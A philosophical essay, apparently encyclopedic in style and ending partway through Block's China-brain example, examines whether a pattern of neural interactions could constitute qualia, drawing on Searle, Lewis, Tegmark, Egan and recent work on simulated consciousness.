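# Can an Abstract Pattern of Neural Interactions Constitute Qualia?

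## The question and the terms it needs

When a person looks at a ripe tomato, light reaches the retina, cells there change their electrical state, and activity passes from the eye to the visual cortex. The person also sees red, and there is something it is like to see it. Philosophers call this aspect of an experience its phenomenal character, or its qualia (singular "quale"). Examples include the look of red, the hurt of a pain, and the smell of sea air. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Qualia*, Michael Tye describes qualia as central to the mind-body problem, which is how minds fit into a physical world.

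Several descriptions can be true of the neurons of the person looking at the tomato at the same moment. A chemist could list the ions that cross each membrane. A physiologist could leave out the ions and record only which cells fired and when. A theorist could leave out the cells too, and write down only how the states of the system depend on one another. The question is which of these descriptions, if any, captures what the redness consists in, and in particular whether the theorist's does. Anyone who thinks it does has to accept that anything with the same pattern of dependence would have the same experience, whatever it is made of, while anyone who disagrees has to explain what the theorist left out that matters.

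### Qualia and constitution

How "qualia" is defined can inadvertently settle the question. C. S. Peirce brought "quale" into philosophy in 1866, and in 1929 C. I. Lewis used "qualia" for the properties of sense-data, the non-physical inner pictures that some philosophers took perceivers to be aware of. Belief in sense-data then declined. By the second half of the century, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the word was largely no longer tied to sense-data and meant phenomenal character, or what an experience is like for the one who has it. But Tye also records narrower uses that survive. Many philosophers reserve "qualia" for intrinsic features of experience that represent nothing, where "intrinsic" means that a thing has the feature regardless of its relations to other things. Daniel Dennett adds that qualia would have to be non-physical, impossible to put into words,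 and known to their owner without any chance of error. No physical pattern can constitute qualia if they are non-physical by definition, nor can a causal role linking stimuli to behaviour if they are intrinsic by definition. Of these definitions, only phenomenal character leaves the question open.

One thing constitutes another if it is what the other consists in. An electrical discharge constitutes lightning. The separation of charge in a cloud causes lightning, and thunder accompanies it, but neither constitutes it. Light from the tomato likewise causes the experience of red but, on most views, is not part of what the redness consists in. Constitution is harder to distinguish from correlation than from causation. A neural state could occur whenever someone sees red without constituting the experience, because it helps cause the experience, results from it, or shares a cause with it.

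The distinction matters because consciousness science is built on the search for neural correlates, the minimal brain activity sufficient for a given experience. Miller (2007), in *On the correlation/constitution distinction problem (and other hard problems)*, argued that distinguishing the correlates of consciousness from its constitution is a hard problem in its own right. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, held that no strategy for doing so was evident. If he is right, brain recordings alone may not show whether redness consists in ion flow, firing or a pattern of dependence, since the three occur together in an ordinary brain. Philosophers have therefore relied on imagined cases in which some of these occur without the others.

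Supervenience is also weaker than constitution. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ without some difference in the second. The surface area of a sphere supervenes on its volume, since two spheres of equal volume must have equal areas, but the area does not consist in the volume. Tye draws the same distinction among theories that explain qualia by what experiences represent. Some identify qualia with representational contents, while others claim only that experiences with the same content must have the same qualia, which leaves open what qualia are. A pattern of neural interaction could likewise determine the character of an experience without being that character.

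The claim that redness simply is a certain pattern is bolder. If it is true, the pattern could never occur without redness, because nothing can occur without itself. A critic could therefore refute the claim by establishing that even one system could have the pattern and feel nothing. Imagining such a system is not enough, because people can imagine things that turn out to be impossible.

### Abstract and concrete, type and token

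"Abstract" has two senses that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* (2001) treats as closest to standard the criterion that an object is abstract if and only if it has no location in space and causes nothing. Numbers are the usual example of abstract objects, while rocks and people are concrete. The criterion has hard cases, such as chess. People interact causally only with particular boards, players and matches, not with the game itself, but the game seems to have begun at some time and place, unlike the number seven. Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement criterion.

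In the other sense of the word, to abstract is to attend to some features of a thing and ignore the rest. Richard Dedekind, defining the numbers in 1888, proposed to "neglect the special character of the elements" and keep only the fact that they are distinct and the relations between them. Abstraction of this kind comes in degrees, and the thing described can be concrete. A weather map leaves out nearly everything about a storm, but the storm is still a physical event that has a location and can damage buildings.

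The distinction between types and tokens applies throughout. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, gives the example of a note on which the word "homework" appears three times, which makes three tokens of one type. Similarly, pain as a type is common after surgery, though no particular pain is. The claim that mental states are physical states is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that each particular pain is some particular physical event, or that pain as a type is a physical type. A philosopher can accept the first claim and reject the second.

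The question of what redness consists in is about a type of experience rather than a single occurrence of it. Suppose that a person's experience of a tomato at noon today is a particular event in the visual cortex. That event is at once a flow of ions, a burst of neural firing and an instance of a pattern of dependence among neurons. Identifying the experience with the event does not settle which of these makes it an experience of red, or what another creature would need to have in common with that person to see red too.

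### A circuit of two neurons

A small circuit illustrates these distinctions. Two neurons, A and B, each receive a steady input strong enough to make them fire, and each inhibits the other. Time runs in short, equal steps, and a neuron is on at the next step if and only if the other is off now. With 1 for on, 0 for off, and A's state written first, the circuit has four possible states, each with exactly one successor.

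| State now (A, B) | State at the next step (A, B) |
|---|---|
| 00 | 11 |
| 11 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 10 |

If both neurons are off at the start, both turn on, then both turn off, and the circuit keeps alternating for as long as it runs. If one starts on and the other off, nothing changes, because the active neuron keeps the other silent and the silent one does not stop it from firing. On most views a circuit this small feels nothing, but it is a useful example because all its possible behaviour can be listed in four lines.

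The most detailed of three descriptions of the circuit is in terms of ions. When A fires, sodium ions rush in through its membrane and potassium ions flow out, which produces a brief pulse of voltage. The pulse travels to A's terminals, where A releases a chemical transmitter. The transmitter opens channels that let chloride ions into B, and these keep B's voltage below its firing threshold.

A spike description of neurons A and B includes only when each fired. It omits the ions, the transmitter and the shape of the pulse, so a neuron with quite different ion channels would fit the same description if it fired at the same times.

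The table also discards the length of a step, the exact moment of firing within it, the fact that "on" means a spike, and the fact that A and B are cells. Two electrical relays with the right wiring would satisfy the table. So would two people with torches, if each person's torch is on after a signal exactly when the other's was off before it. But the table contains information that a record of spikes from a single run may lack. If the circuit starts at 01, B keeps firing and A stays silent, so the record doesn't show what would have followed from 00. The table's other three rows are still true of the circuit. A pattern of interaction is the way a system's states depend on one another, which includes more than the sequence of states the system happens to pass through.

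The table can be abstracted further. We can call a state "same" if the two neurons agree and "different" if they do not. Then "same" always leads to "same" and "different" to "different". The grain of a description is how finely it divides a system into parts, states and moments. At this coarser grain, the circuit never changes, even while both neurons switch at every step. Tye gives the example of two computers that always multiply their inputs correctly. They match at a coarse level but may run very different programs. So the phrase "the same pattern of interaction" is incomplete until someone specifies a grain. Campero (2024), in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, considers the choice of level unsettled in computational theories of experience.

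### Three things called an abstract description

People who ask whether an abstract description could constitute an experience may have any of three things in mind. The simplest is the description itself, either the four printed lines above or a text, equation, diagram or computer model that carries the same information. The second is the abstract structure that the description specifies, a set of positions and relations that leaves open what occupies the positions. The third is the pattern of interaction as it occurs in a particular circuit or brain.

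The description, the structure and the pattern in the neurons are distinct, because one can change while another stays the same. Printing the table in two books produces two descriptions, but there is still one structure and there are no new neurons. Replacing the table with the rule "each is on next exactly when the other is off now" changes the description but not the structure. If both neurons die, the pattern in that circuit is gone, but the books are unchanged, and so is the structure, if abstract structures exist at all.

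Theorists of computation face the same ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that some take the mathematics of computing to define abstract objects, while others take it to supply abstract descriptions. Both camps then have to say what it takes for a physical system to implement, or carry out, a computation, and the conditions for implementation are disputed. Modelling a system with a program is not enough, since a program that models a river does not show that the river computes anything.

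A pattern of neural interactions in a living brain occurs at a particular place and time, and the activity that makes it up has causes and effects. The pattern is abstract only in the sense that someone can specify it while ignoring most of the brain's physical detail. The objection that no abstraction could hurt or look red is clearly right about a written description of the pattern, but much less clearly right about the brain activity itself.

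### From the 1960s to 2026

In the late 1950s U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart argued that types of sensation are types of brain process. Hilary Putnam drew on computing for an alternative. Alan Turing had described his abstract machines in 1936, and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had published their artificial neurons in 1943. A Turing machine's table of instructions defines each state by what leads to it and what it leads to, regardless of the hardware. In the 1960s Putnam proposed that pain is a state of this kind, which would allow physically very different creatures to share it. His proposal became functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (Elamrani, 2025) traces the objections that followed. In 1978 Ned Block imagined a vast population linked by radio, with each person doing the job of one neuron, and found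 it implausible that the whole would feel anything. In 1980 John Searle described a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he does not understand. In the mid-1990s David Chalmers asked why any of the brain's information processing is accompanied by experience, and named this the hard problem.

The dispute has revived with the progress of artificial intelligence. Elamrani found 166 results on Google Scholar for "artificial consciousness" or "machine consciousness" from 1950 to 2009, and 480 from 2020 to the time of writing. In March 2026 Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who stated that the views were not his employer's, published *The Abstraction Fallacy*. He argued that computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description" rather than an intrinsic physical process, and that it needs a conscious agent to sort continuous physics into a finite set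 of meaningful states. For the two neurons, this would mean that somebody has to decide which voltages count as 1. The paper had 28,304 downloads within six weeks, according to the trade publication PPC Land, and drew objections. In *Computation Enables Action*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, a writer who had followed the subject since the mid-1970s did not claim to have evidence that anyone had yet built a conscious system, but found it absurd to think that nobody could.

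### The main answers

Functionalists explain the redness of the experience by its causal role, though they disagree about whether the redness is that role or the state that fills it. Computational functionalists say that implementing the right computation is enough for the experience, whether in neurons or in anything else. Identity theorists say that the redness is a physical state of the brain, described in physical or biological terms. Structuralists about qualia say that an experience's relations to other experiences or states fully determine its character.

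Representationalists explain qualia by what an experience represents, such as the colour of a tomato's skin. Relationalists say that in ordinary perception, the tomato itself and its visible properties constitute what seeing it is like. Russellian monists hold that the basic constituents of matter have intrinsic natures that physics does not describe, and that experience depends on some of these natures. Dualists say that qualia are not physical. Strong illusionists say that experiences seem to have phenomenal character but do not.

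## Descriptions, unrealised structures and simulations

### A book that records a brain

In *A Conversation with Einstein's Brain* (1981), a dialogue by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, Achilles and the Tortoise discuss an enormous book that records Albert Einstein's brain as it was when he died, with one page per neuron. Each page gives, in numbers, which other neurons that neuron connects to, how much input makes it fire, and how these values change with use. To ask Einstein a question, a reader converts its sounds into values for the neurons of hearing, looks up those pages, works out which neurons fire next, turns to their pages, and continues until reaching the neurons that would have moved Einstein's mouth. If the record is accurate, the result is the answer Einstein would have given. A reader could also start with the response of the retinal cells to light from a tomato.

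While the book sits closed on a shelf, nothing in it interacts. In the living brain, silencing neuron A would have changed what neuron B did, but crossing out a number on A's page does not change the ink on B's page. The closed book therefore lacks the pattern of interactions it describes, and a functionalist can deny that it experiences redness as firmly as a biologist can. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, trace the general point to Alfred Korzybski's 1933 dictum that the map is not the territory, and add that a description can predict a system accurately without being that system. Lerchner, in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, compares believing otherwise to expecting the formula for gravity to exert weight.

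Someone could reply that the information in the book, rather than the ink, would constitute qualia. But the same information could be moved to a hard disk, so it is the structure that different descriptions share, and that proposal has its own problems.

Once a reader opens the book and works through its rules, the marks do depend on one another. The reader uses the number on A's page to work out what to write on B's page, so if A's number had been different, B's would have been too. This dependence runs through the reader's eyes and pencil instead of through synapses, and it lasts only while the reader is working. The process is also very slow. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so a reader who spent one second on each neuron's page would need more than 2,700 years to update every page once.

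The reader would see only columns of figures during those centuries, never red. If anything saw red, it would be the whole process of reader, book and pencil. Computational functionalists who think that speed and material don't matter have to take that possibility seriously, which many people regard as a reason to reject their view. Either way, the candidate for seeing red is a physical process that includes the written description, not the description by itself.

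### Structures that nothing realises

The abstract structure that all copies of the Einstein book share seems to be the wrong kind of thing to be an experience. A headache can start at breakfast, end at noon and make someone take an aspirin. By the usual criterion, abstract objects cause nothing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it makes no sense to ask where the cosine function was last Tuesday. Anything identical with a headache must have all of the headache's properties, so no abstract object is a headache.

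The premise about duration is harder to reject than the premise about the aspirin, because hardly anyone denies that headaches end. Some philosophers would reject the aspirin premise because they believe in epiphenomenal qualia, which the brain causes but which cause nothing in turn. The encyclopedia notes that few people would call such qualia abstract, so a lack of effects may not be enough to make something abstract. Lerchner, by contrast, argues that pain must have physical power if it is to explain why air moves when someone says "I am in pain".

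The argument is also about particular headaches, and it leaves open whether headache as a type is an abstract structure that they share. A defender of patterns can accept every step and still say that an experience occurs whenever something concrete has the right structure. The argument does seem to exclude an experience with nothing concrete to have it.

A few writers have defended even that. Their main reply to the argument is that time and causation should be looked for among the parts of a structure rather than in the structure as a whole. Treated as pure mathematics, the table for the two neurons is a set of four states with a rule that leads from each to the next. The set as a whole did not begin at any time, but inside it 11 comes after 00 because of the rule. Physics encourages a similar view of the actual universe. On a common reading of relativity, spacetime is a four-dimensional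 whole that does not itself change. Time is one of its dimensions, so spacetime did not start at some moment in an outer time, and the three hours of a headache are the headache's extent along that dimension. If duration and causation are relations among the parts of a whole, the parts of a mathematical structure could stand in the same relations, and it would be as mistaken to ask when the structure occurs as to ask when spacetime does.

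The physicist Max Tegmark built a theory of everything on this reply in *The Mathematical Universe* (2008). He assumed that there is an external reality wholly independent of human beings. A complete description of it would have to make sense to any intelligence, so it could not rely on words such as "particle" or "red", which get their meaning from human life. Without such words, only entities and the relations among them are left, and that is what mathematicians mean by a structure. Tegmark then argued, controversially, that if the description leaves nothing out, reality is itself a mathematical structure rather than something that merely matches one. And if no extra ingredient turns a structure into a physical world, then every structure is equally a physical world, and all of them exist in the same sense. Some have parts complex enough to be aware of themselves, and those parts experience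 the passage of time even though the structure as a whole never changes. On this view, running a simulation of a world cannot create it, and could at most describe a world that exists anyway.

The novelist Greg Egan developed a related idea in *Permutation City* (1994). A man experiments on a computer copy of himself, who counts aloud while the computer calculates his states at longer and longer intervals, then in scrambled order, then on hardware spread around the world. The copy notices no difference, because each of his moments includes memories of the earlier ones whatever the order of calculation. He concludes that the order and location of the physical events are irrelevant to him, and that the computer may be irrelevant too. On this view, events scattered at random across the universe, the "dust", would include all of his states, and those states would make up his life without anyone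 arranging them.

Egan's experiment has a weak point, because a computer ordinarily can't calculate the copy's eighth second without first calculating the seventh. The two-neuron circuit is an exception. If it starts at 00, it alternates between 00 and 11, so anyone can tell that its state at step 1,000,001 is 11 without calculating the earlier steps. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for a brain. The scrambled run would therefore probably replay the results of an earlier calculation done in order, and the copy's experience could belong to that earlier calculation.

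In his 1998 essay *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that consciousness does not require any special arrangement of matter. The voltages in a computer amount to a simulated person only under some scheme for interpreting them, and under a longer and stranger scheme the movements of atoms in a rock amount to the same person. Moravec concluded that conscious beings exist for themselves even if no computer runs them and no onlooker recognises them. He reasoned that schemes of interpretation exist as mathematical possibilities whether or not anyone writes them down, and that a conscious being is one that interprets itself as conscious. One could instead conclude from the dependence on interpretation that simulated people are never real.

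All three proposals admit too many structures. If every structure exists, so does every structure in which the regularities hold until this moment and then fail. Two neurons have four possible joint states at each step. Over the next ten steps there are 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of states, and from any given start the rule allows exactly one. The other 1,048,575 also exist, since an arbitrary list is as much a mathematical structure as a lawful one. For a person looking at a tomato, there are many corresponding structures in which the tomato turns into a trumpet a second from now and the person survives to see it. If all these continuations count equally, anyone who believes the theory should expect chaos immediately. Yet the world stays orderly, far more so than observers seem to need in order to survive. Egan himself has given this as his reason for not believing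 the dust theory outside fiction.

Defenders can answer by giving the structures unequal weights. One proposal favours structures that a short computer program can specify, for instance by halving the weight for each extra binary digit in the program. The two-neuron rule takes about a line of code however long the circuit runs, whereas a random sequence usually needs a program about as long as itself, so lawful worlds would receive most of the weight. Tegmark also considered admitting only computable structures, and he treated the choice of weights as an open problem. But the weights are not part of any of the structures. If a simple structure counts for more than a messy one, some further fact must explain why, and that fact begins to resemble the physical realisation that the theory was supposed to do without. This objection does not refute the theory, partly because there is no single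 natural way to count infinitely many structures equally either, but it leaves the theory with no agreed account of why experience is orderly.

Even if Tegmark is right, his theory supports the claim that abstract patterns constitute qualia less than it appears to. A brain would be a mathematical structure, but so would a rock. The brain's structure would include both the relations among ions in the visual cortex and the coarser relations among neural firings, and we would still need to determine which of these constitute redness.

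### Searle's storm

A running simulation avoids the problem of duration because it is a physical process in which transistors switch and current flows, with a beginning, an end and effects. John Searle nonetheless argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that running a program is not enough for a mind. He was mainly concerned with understanding, but he also applied the point to pain and love. MIT course notes on one of his later articles describe the question as whether the program by itself is "constitutive of thinking", whatever material it runs on.

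Searle's argument from storms is only a few sentences long in the original. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. A computer that simulates a fire or a rainstorm burns nothing down and leaves nobody wet.
2. All the computer has in such a case is an input, an output, and a program that turns one into the other.
3. A computer that simulates a mind has nothing more than this.
4. Pain and understanding, like fires and rainstorms, take more than this.

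It follows that the simulation is not enough for pain or understanding. Later writers have mostly made the same argument with different examples. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) adds that a perfectly simulated kidney filters no blood. Lerchner's example is a graphics chip that may simulate photosynthesis correctly but will not make any glucose. Similarly, no simulation of a stomach has ever digested a meal.

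Simulating some other processes carries them out. A program that simulates an abacus adds numbers correctly, and one that simulates a clerk alphabetising names puts the names in alphabetical order. A person who loses to a simulated chess player has lost a game of chess. The difference lies in what each process requires. Rain has to be falling water and photosynthesis has to produce sugar, whereas sorting is defined by how the output list relates to the input list, a relation that a simulation of sorting preserves.

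The whole dispute is about the fourth premise, that experience belongs with rain and not with sorting. When a laptop simulates the two neurons, no chloride flows, but the stored value for B at each step does depend on the stored value for A at the step before. The laptop would therefore lack an experience that consisted in the chloride, but it might have one that consisted in the pattern of dependence. The storm illustrates the view that experience is like chloride, but it is not evidence for that view. It does refute the principle that a good enough simulation of anything is a case of that thing, but hardly anyone holds that principle.

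Lerchner also discusses the artificial heart, which is a more useful example than the storm because it reproduces part of what a natural heart does. Both pump blood, but a natural heart also releases hormones, helps to regulate metabolism and exchanges signals with the nervous system. Lerchner notes that patients with mechanical hearts often suffer subtle deficits as a result, and he concludes that the device reproduces a coarse map of one selected function, not the organ's full biology. That is true, but the device moves real blood, so its pumping is not merely simulated. An artificial neuron that reproduced only the firing of a natural one would likewise leave out the cell's metabolism and chemical signals. That would matter for redness if redness depended on those processes, but not if the firing were enough.

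Searle defended the fourth premise against the reply that brains and computers, unlike storms, process information, and that processing information is the essence of the mental. If "processing information" means what people do when they think about arithmetic, he argued, then computers don't do it, because a machine that prints "4" has no idea that 4 means anything. If it means only that something goes in, changes and comes out, then stomachs, thermostats and rainstorms do it too, and it gives computers no special link to brains. The first half of this argument implies that even a calculator adds only as its users interpret it. Lerchner extends this idea to all computation, which he claims depends on a mapmaker. The second half is an objection to the view that information processing in general is enough for a mind. It is a weaker objection to the view that one very particular pattern is enough,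 since stomachs and thermostats do not have the pattern of a visual cortex.

His other reason bears more directly on neurons. Searle imagined a man who operates a huge set of water pipes, following a manual that tells him which valves to open. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Questions in Chinese go in, and after the man opens the right sequence of valves, correct answers come out. Searle held that neither the man, nor the pipes, nor the two together understand Chinese, and added that the man could memorise the whole arrangement and run it in his imagination. Since the pipes share the formal structure of the neural firings, he concluded that understanding cannot consist in that structure. He called the structure a "formal shadow" and said that what counts is the brain's causal power to produce mental states.

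A defender of patterns can't dismiss this case as a mere description, because water really moves through the pipes. But the defender can ask how Searle knows that nothing there understands or feels. In the same article he calls water pipes "the wrong kind of stuff", which is the conclusion he needs to establish. He accepted that materials other than neurons could be the right kind, saying that a creature with a different chemistry might have a mind and that whether it did was an empirical matter. Bishop and Nasuto emphasise this in their defence of him, and Lerchner agrees that an artificial system could be conscious if it had the necessary physical dynamics. They all hold that some causal powers of brains are essential to experience and that running a program does not supply them. None of them has yet identified those powers precisely enough to check which materials have them.

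Lerchner argues that real pain has causal effects, whereas simulated pain has none in the machine. A logic gate in a computer, he writes, switches because a voltage has crossed a threshold, not because something hurts, and it would have switched even if the symbols it carried referred to nothing. But a neuron in someone with toothache also fires because its voltage crosses a threshold, and a physiologist can explain the firing without mentioning the pain. Lerchner would say that the physical process in the neuron constitutes the pain, so the pain gets its causal power from the physics. A functionalist, however, can say the same about the activity in the machine. The argument therefore separates the two cases only for someone who already has another reason to think that the pain is in one and not in the other.

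### Kanai and Ma's four definitions

The term "simulation" covers several relations between a computer and a brain, which is part of the difficulty. Kanai and Ma (2026) defined four of them in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, and the two-neuron circuit can illustrate each.

External simulation is the weakest. One system externally simulates another when an observer reads its states and outputs as standing for the other's. A meteorologist reads certain numbers in a climate model as pressures, and someone could read a column of figures on a screen as the states of A and B. The relation depends on a convention, so it holds only relative to an observer.

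To implement a computation, a physical system must have states that correspond to the computation's states, and it must move between them as the computation would. This has to hold for all the inputs and disturbances that the computation covers. A device that stays at 01 has matched one row of the table, but it implements the circuit only if it would also have followed the other three.

Intrinsic realisation also requires that the states in the correspondence be the system's own. For Kanai and Ma, this means that each group of physical states counted as one computational state must make a real difference to what the system does and how it responds when disturbed. In a pair of relays wired to follow the table, the open and closed states meet this condition. A code that an observer imposes on the relays' microscopic vibrations would not, even if it happened to match the table.

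Duplication also reproduces the physical makeup. A second pair of neurons with the same ion channels and transmitter would duplicate the first pair, but the relays would not.

Kanai and Ma argue that if experience is computational at all, intrinsic realisation is the relation that matters, because external simulation is not enough and duplication is more than is needed. A single machine can also stand in more than one of these relations to a brain. A programmer may treat a computer as a model of someone's visual cortex while the computer's own organisation realises that of the cortex, so calling it a simulation does not settle whether it sees red. Kanai and Ma apply this to simulated water, which wets nothing outside the computer but may still make a simulated body float or dissolve simulated salt. A follower of Searle is unlikely to be persuaded, and could reply that if the simulated body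 does not literally float, then perhaps a simulated toothache does not literally hurt anyone.

Their main result is conditional. Let K(P) stand for the intrinsic organisation of a system P: its states, the transitions between them, and its responses to interventions on its internal parts as well as to its inputs. Suppose that some property of experience, Q, depends on this organisation alone, so that there is a rule F with

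Q(P) = F(K(P)),

and F gives the same result for any two organisations with the same structure. If a machine M realises the organisation of a brain B, then K(M) and K(B) have the same structure, so Q(M) = Q(B). Kanai and Ma are open about how little the proof does. It follows almost at once from the definitions, and everything contentious is in the assumption that Q depends on organisation alone, which they do not claim to have established. They also don't claim that any existing computer meets the condition.

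The argument also has an approximate version, since no machine will match a noisy, changing brain exactly. If the organisations of the brain and the machine differ by less than ε, and differences in experience are never more than L times as large as differences in organisation, then their experiences differ by less than Lε. A critic may doubt that such a limit holds, because a tiny chemical change might alter experience drastically. The reply is that, in that case, the chemical variables belong in the description of the organisation.

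The result also does not show that the organisation constitutes the experience. Kanai and Ma note that it would hold equally if the two were distinct and linked by some bridging principle. Even if every premise is granted, it follows only that systems with the same organisation share their redness. This is supervenience, in the same way that spheres with the same area have the same volume, though area does not constitute volume.

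The result does require anyone who says that a simulated brain cannot be conscious to name a structure that the simulation lacks and explain why experience requires it. Saying that a simulation is not the real thing is no longer enough. Kanai and Ma illustrate the first task with a system of two variables, x and y, each either 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, while y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the current input is 1, and 0 otherwise. One machine keeps x and y in two registers and updates them at each step. Another uses new components for every step, wired in a one-way sequence with no loops, and gives identical outputs for any input up to a fixed length. Holding the first machine's y register at 1 alters everything that follows. The second machine has no single component that could be held in this way, because a different one represents y at each step. If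 a theory of consciousness requires a lasting feedback loop, the second machine lacks a specific structure that the theory requires, even though no test of inputs and outputs up to that length could reveal the difference.

A biologist could list much more that a laptop lacks, including membranes, transmitters, metabolism and a body to keep alive. Kanai and Ma accept that any of these may turn out to be essential, in which case a digital simulation without them would fail. But they ask why the material itself should matter, beyond the fact that every mind studied so far is made of it. That is a fair question, but functionalists have a similar one to answer. However precisely they specify a pattern of dependence, they still have to explain why having that pattern should be enough for something to look red.

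## The functional role and the physical state that fills it

One functionalist answer appeals to the meaning of words such as "pain". If "pain" means whatever state does a certain job, then asking why the state that does the job is pain is like asking why every widow has lost a spouse. David Lewis stated this answer most precisely. His method also reveals an ambiguity in functionalism, since pain could be the job or the state that does it.

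### Defining pain by its causes and effects

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) starts with a country-house murder. A detective tells the guests that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a bomb in the attic, and so on. The guests have never heard these names, and all they know about X is what X did in the story. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all of this, and that no other three people did, they have to conclude that X is Plum. This identity follows from the story and the facts, so the guests aren't adopting it just to keep their theory simple.

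Lewis proposed that mental words work in the same way. For these words, the story consists of the platitudes everyone knows about how mental states are causally related to stimuli, behavior, and one another. He called it a myth that anybody had ever introduced the word "pain" by telling such a story, but he hypothesized that the word means what it would have meant if somebody had.

A full collection of platitudes would be very long, but three are enough to show the method:

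1. Injury tends to cause pain.
2. Pain tends to cause distress.
3. Pain and distress together tend to cause crying out.

"Injury" and "crying out" are words that the audience already understands, while "pain" and "distress" are the words to define. Lewis replaces each of these with a variable and says that something fits. The result is called a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey:

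*There are states x and y such that injury tends to cause x, x tends to cause y, and x and y together tend to cause crying out.*

If T(x, y) abbreviates the three clauses, the sentence is ∃x∃y T(x, y). It contains no mental words, but everything that the original theory implied about injuries and cries still follows from it. Lewis then adds that exactly one pair of states fits, which yields the definitions:

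pain = the first member of the only pair (x, y) such that T(x, y)

distress = the second member of that pair

The method defines "pain" and "distress" together, so the account of pain can mention distress without being circular. Lewis also allowed for mistakes in the platitudes, so two states can still be pain and distress if they satisfy most of them or come close enough. He treated colour experience the same way, suggesting that the sensation of red is roughly the state that red things tend to cause in someone whose eyes are open in good light.

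The requirement that only one pair fit is demanding. In the two-neuron circuit, the rule is that each neuron is on next exactly when the other is off now. This rule fits A and B in either order, so it doesn't distinguish their roles and can define neither. The theory of pain avoids this problem because distress does not generally cause pain, so swapping the two states would make the theory's second clause false. Definitions by role therefore depend on asymmetries, and the idea of inverted qualia is motivated by doubts about whether the colours have enough of them.

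### The job or the state that does it

Suppose physiologists discover that in human beings a certain kind of neural firing, F, has the causes and effects listed in the three clauses. Lewis argues that pain is then F, because pain is by definition the state that fills the pain role, and the physiologists have found that F fills it. This view, which identifies a mental state with the state that fills its role, is called realiser functionalism. D. M. Armstrong published a similar view in 1968, defining a mental state as a state of the person "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour".

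Role functionalists identify pain with a higher-level property instead, the property of having some state or other that fills the role. A creature c is in pain, on their view, if and only if

∃x∃y (T(x, y) and c is in x).

Fragility allows the same two readings. A wine glass and a biscuit are both fragile, but very different molecular structures make them break easily. "Fragility" could name the particular structure in each, or the property they share of having some structure that makes them break easily. Jones and LaRock, in *Are Qualia Computations or Substances?*, link the popularity of the second reading for pain to an argument Putnam gave in 1967. If pain were a type of brain event, every species that has ever felt pain would need to have had brain events of that type, which Putnam thought implausible.

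The two readings identify phenomenal character with different things. For a role functionalist, the hurt of a pain consists in the higher-level property, which is about as abstract as the table for the two neurons. Anything with that property feels pain, whatever it is made of. For a realiser functionalist, the hurt of a human pain is F, and the role only helps investigators find that state. Realiser functionalism therefore gives much less support than its name suggests to the idea that an abstract pattern constitutes qualia. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) called himself a reductive materialist and said he did not know whether he was a functionalist, because people dispute what the term means.

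Lewis also accepted that pain might not have been F. With different wiring, another state could have filled the role, and "pain" would then have named that state. Saul Kripke objected that "pain" picks out the same thing in every possible situation, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Lewis replied that he did not share this intuition.

### The madman and the Martian

In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis described two creatures that he thought a theory of pain should cover. The madman is a human whose pain has unusual causes and effects. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. The Martian's pain has roughly the usual causes and effects, and he avoids injury, complains and groans much as people do. But he has no neurons, and when someone pinches him, small cavities in his feet inflate.

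A simple identity theory, on which pain is just F, accounts for the madman's pain but not the Martian's. Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* that a simple role theory has the opposite problem, because the madman's state does not fill the pain role. Lewis's solution was to relativise the role to a kind of creature. *Lewisian Semantics for Restricted Type-Identities* states that a creature is in pain if and only if it is in a state that plays the pain role in normal members of its kind. On this account, the madman is in pain because he has F, which fills the role in most people, and the Martian is in pain because he has inflated cavities, which fill the role in most Martians.

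| View | Martian | Madman | What the hurt consists in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple identity theory | Not in pain | In pain | F |
| Simple role functionalism | In pain | Not in pain | Having some state that fills the role |
| Lewis's theory | In pain | In pain | F in humans, inflated cavities in Martians |

Lewis argued that being pain and feeling painful are the same thing, so a theory of what makes a state pain already explains what makes it feel painful. He wrote at the end of "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" that "Pain is a feeling," and Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, takes up the same theme in reply to the defender of qualia. Both passages address a reader who may suspect that he has explained when to apply the word "pain" but left out how the state feels.

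That reply worsens another problem, which Eric Schwitzgebel named in the title of his blog post *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011). If F hurts the madman because of what F does in normal people, then a change in those people could stop it hurting him, even if nothing in his own body changed. Killing everyone in whom F fills the pain role might be enough. Counting the dead as members of his kind would avoid that result, but his pain would still depend on facts about strangers. Lewis cannot reply that the killing would change only the right word for the madman's state and not how it feels, because he holds that a state is pain if and only if it feels painful.

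Philosophers have often ridiculed the theory, as Raven acknowledges in *Is Lewis's Mixed Theory Mixed Up?* (2012). Raven defends a revised version, partly because it explains why in some cases there seems to be no definite answer to whether a creature is in pain. That is an advantage if such cases exist, but anyone who thinks a creature must either be in pain or not will consider it a fault.

### A nation in place of a brain

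Block introduced the radio-linked population in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) to challenge both readings. He imagined an artificial body whose sense organs send signals by radio to the people of China and whose muscles obey the signals they send back. Satellites overhead display a symbol for the current state of the whole system. Each person has one instruction: if this symbol is showing and that input arrives, send this output and change the symbol to that one. Together the instructions make up a table that describes the mind of an actual person, which the nation runs for, say, an hour.

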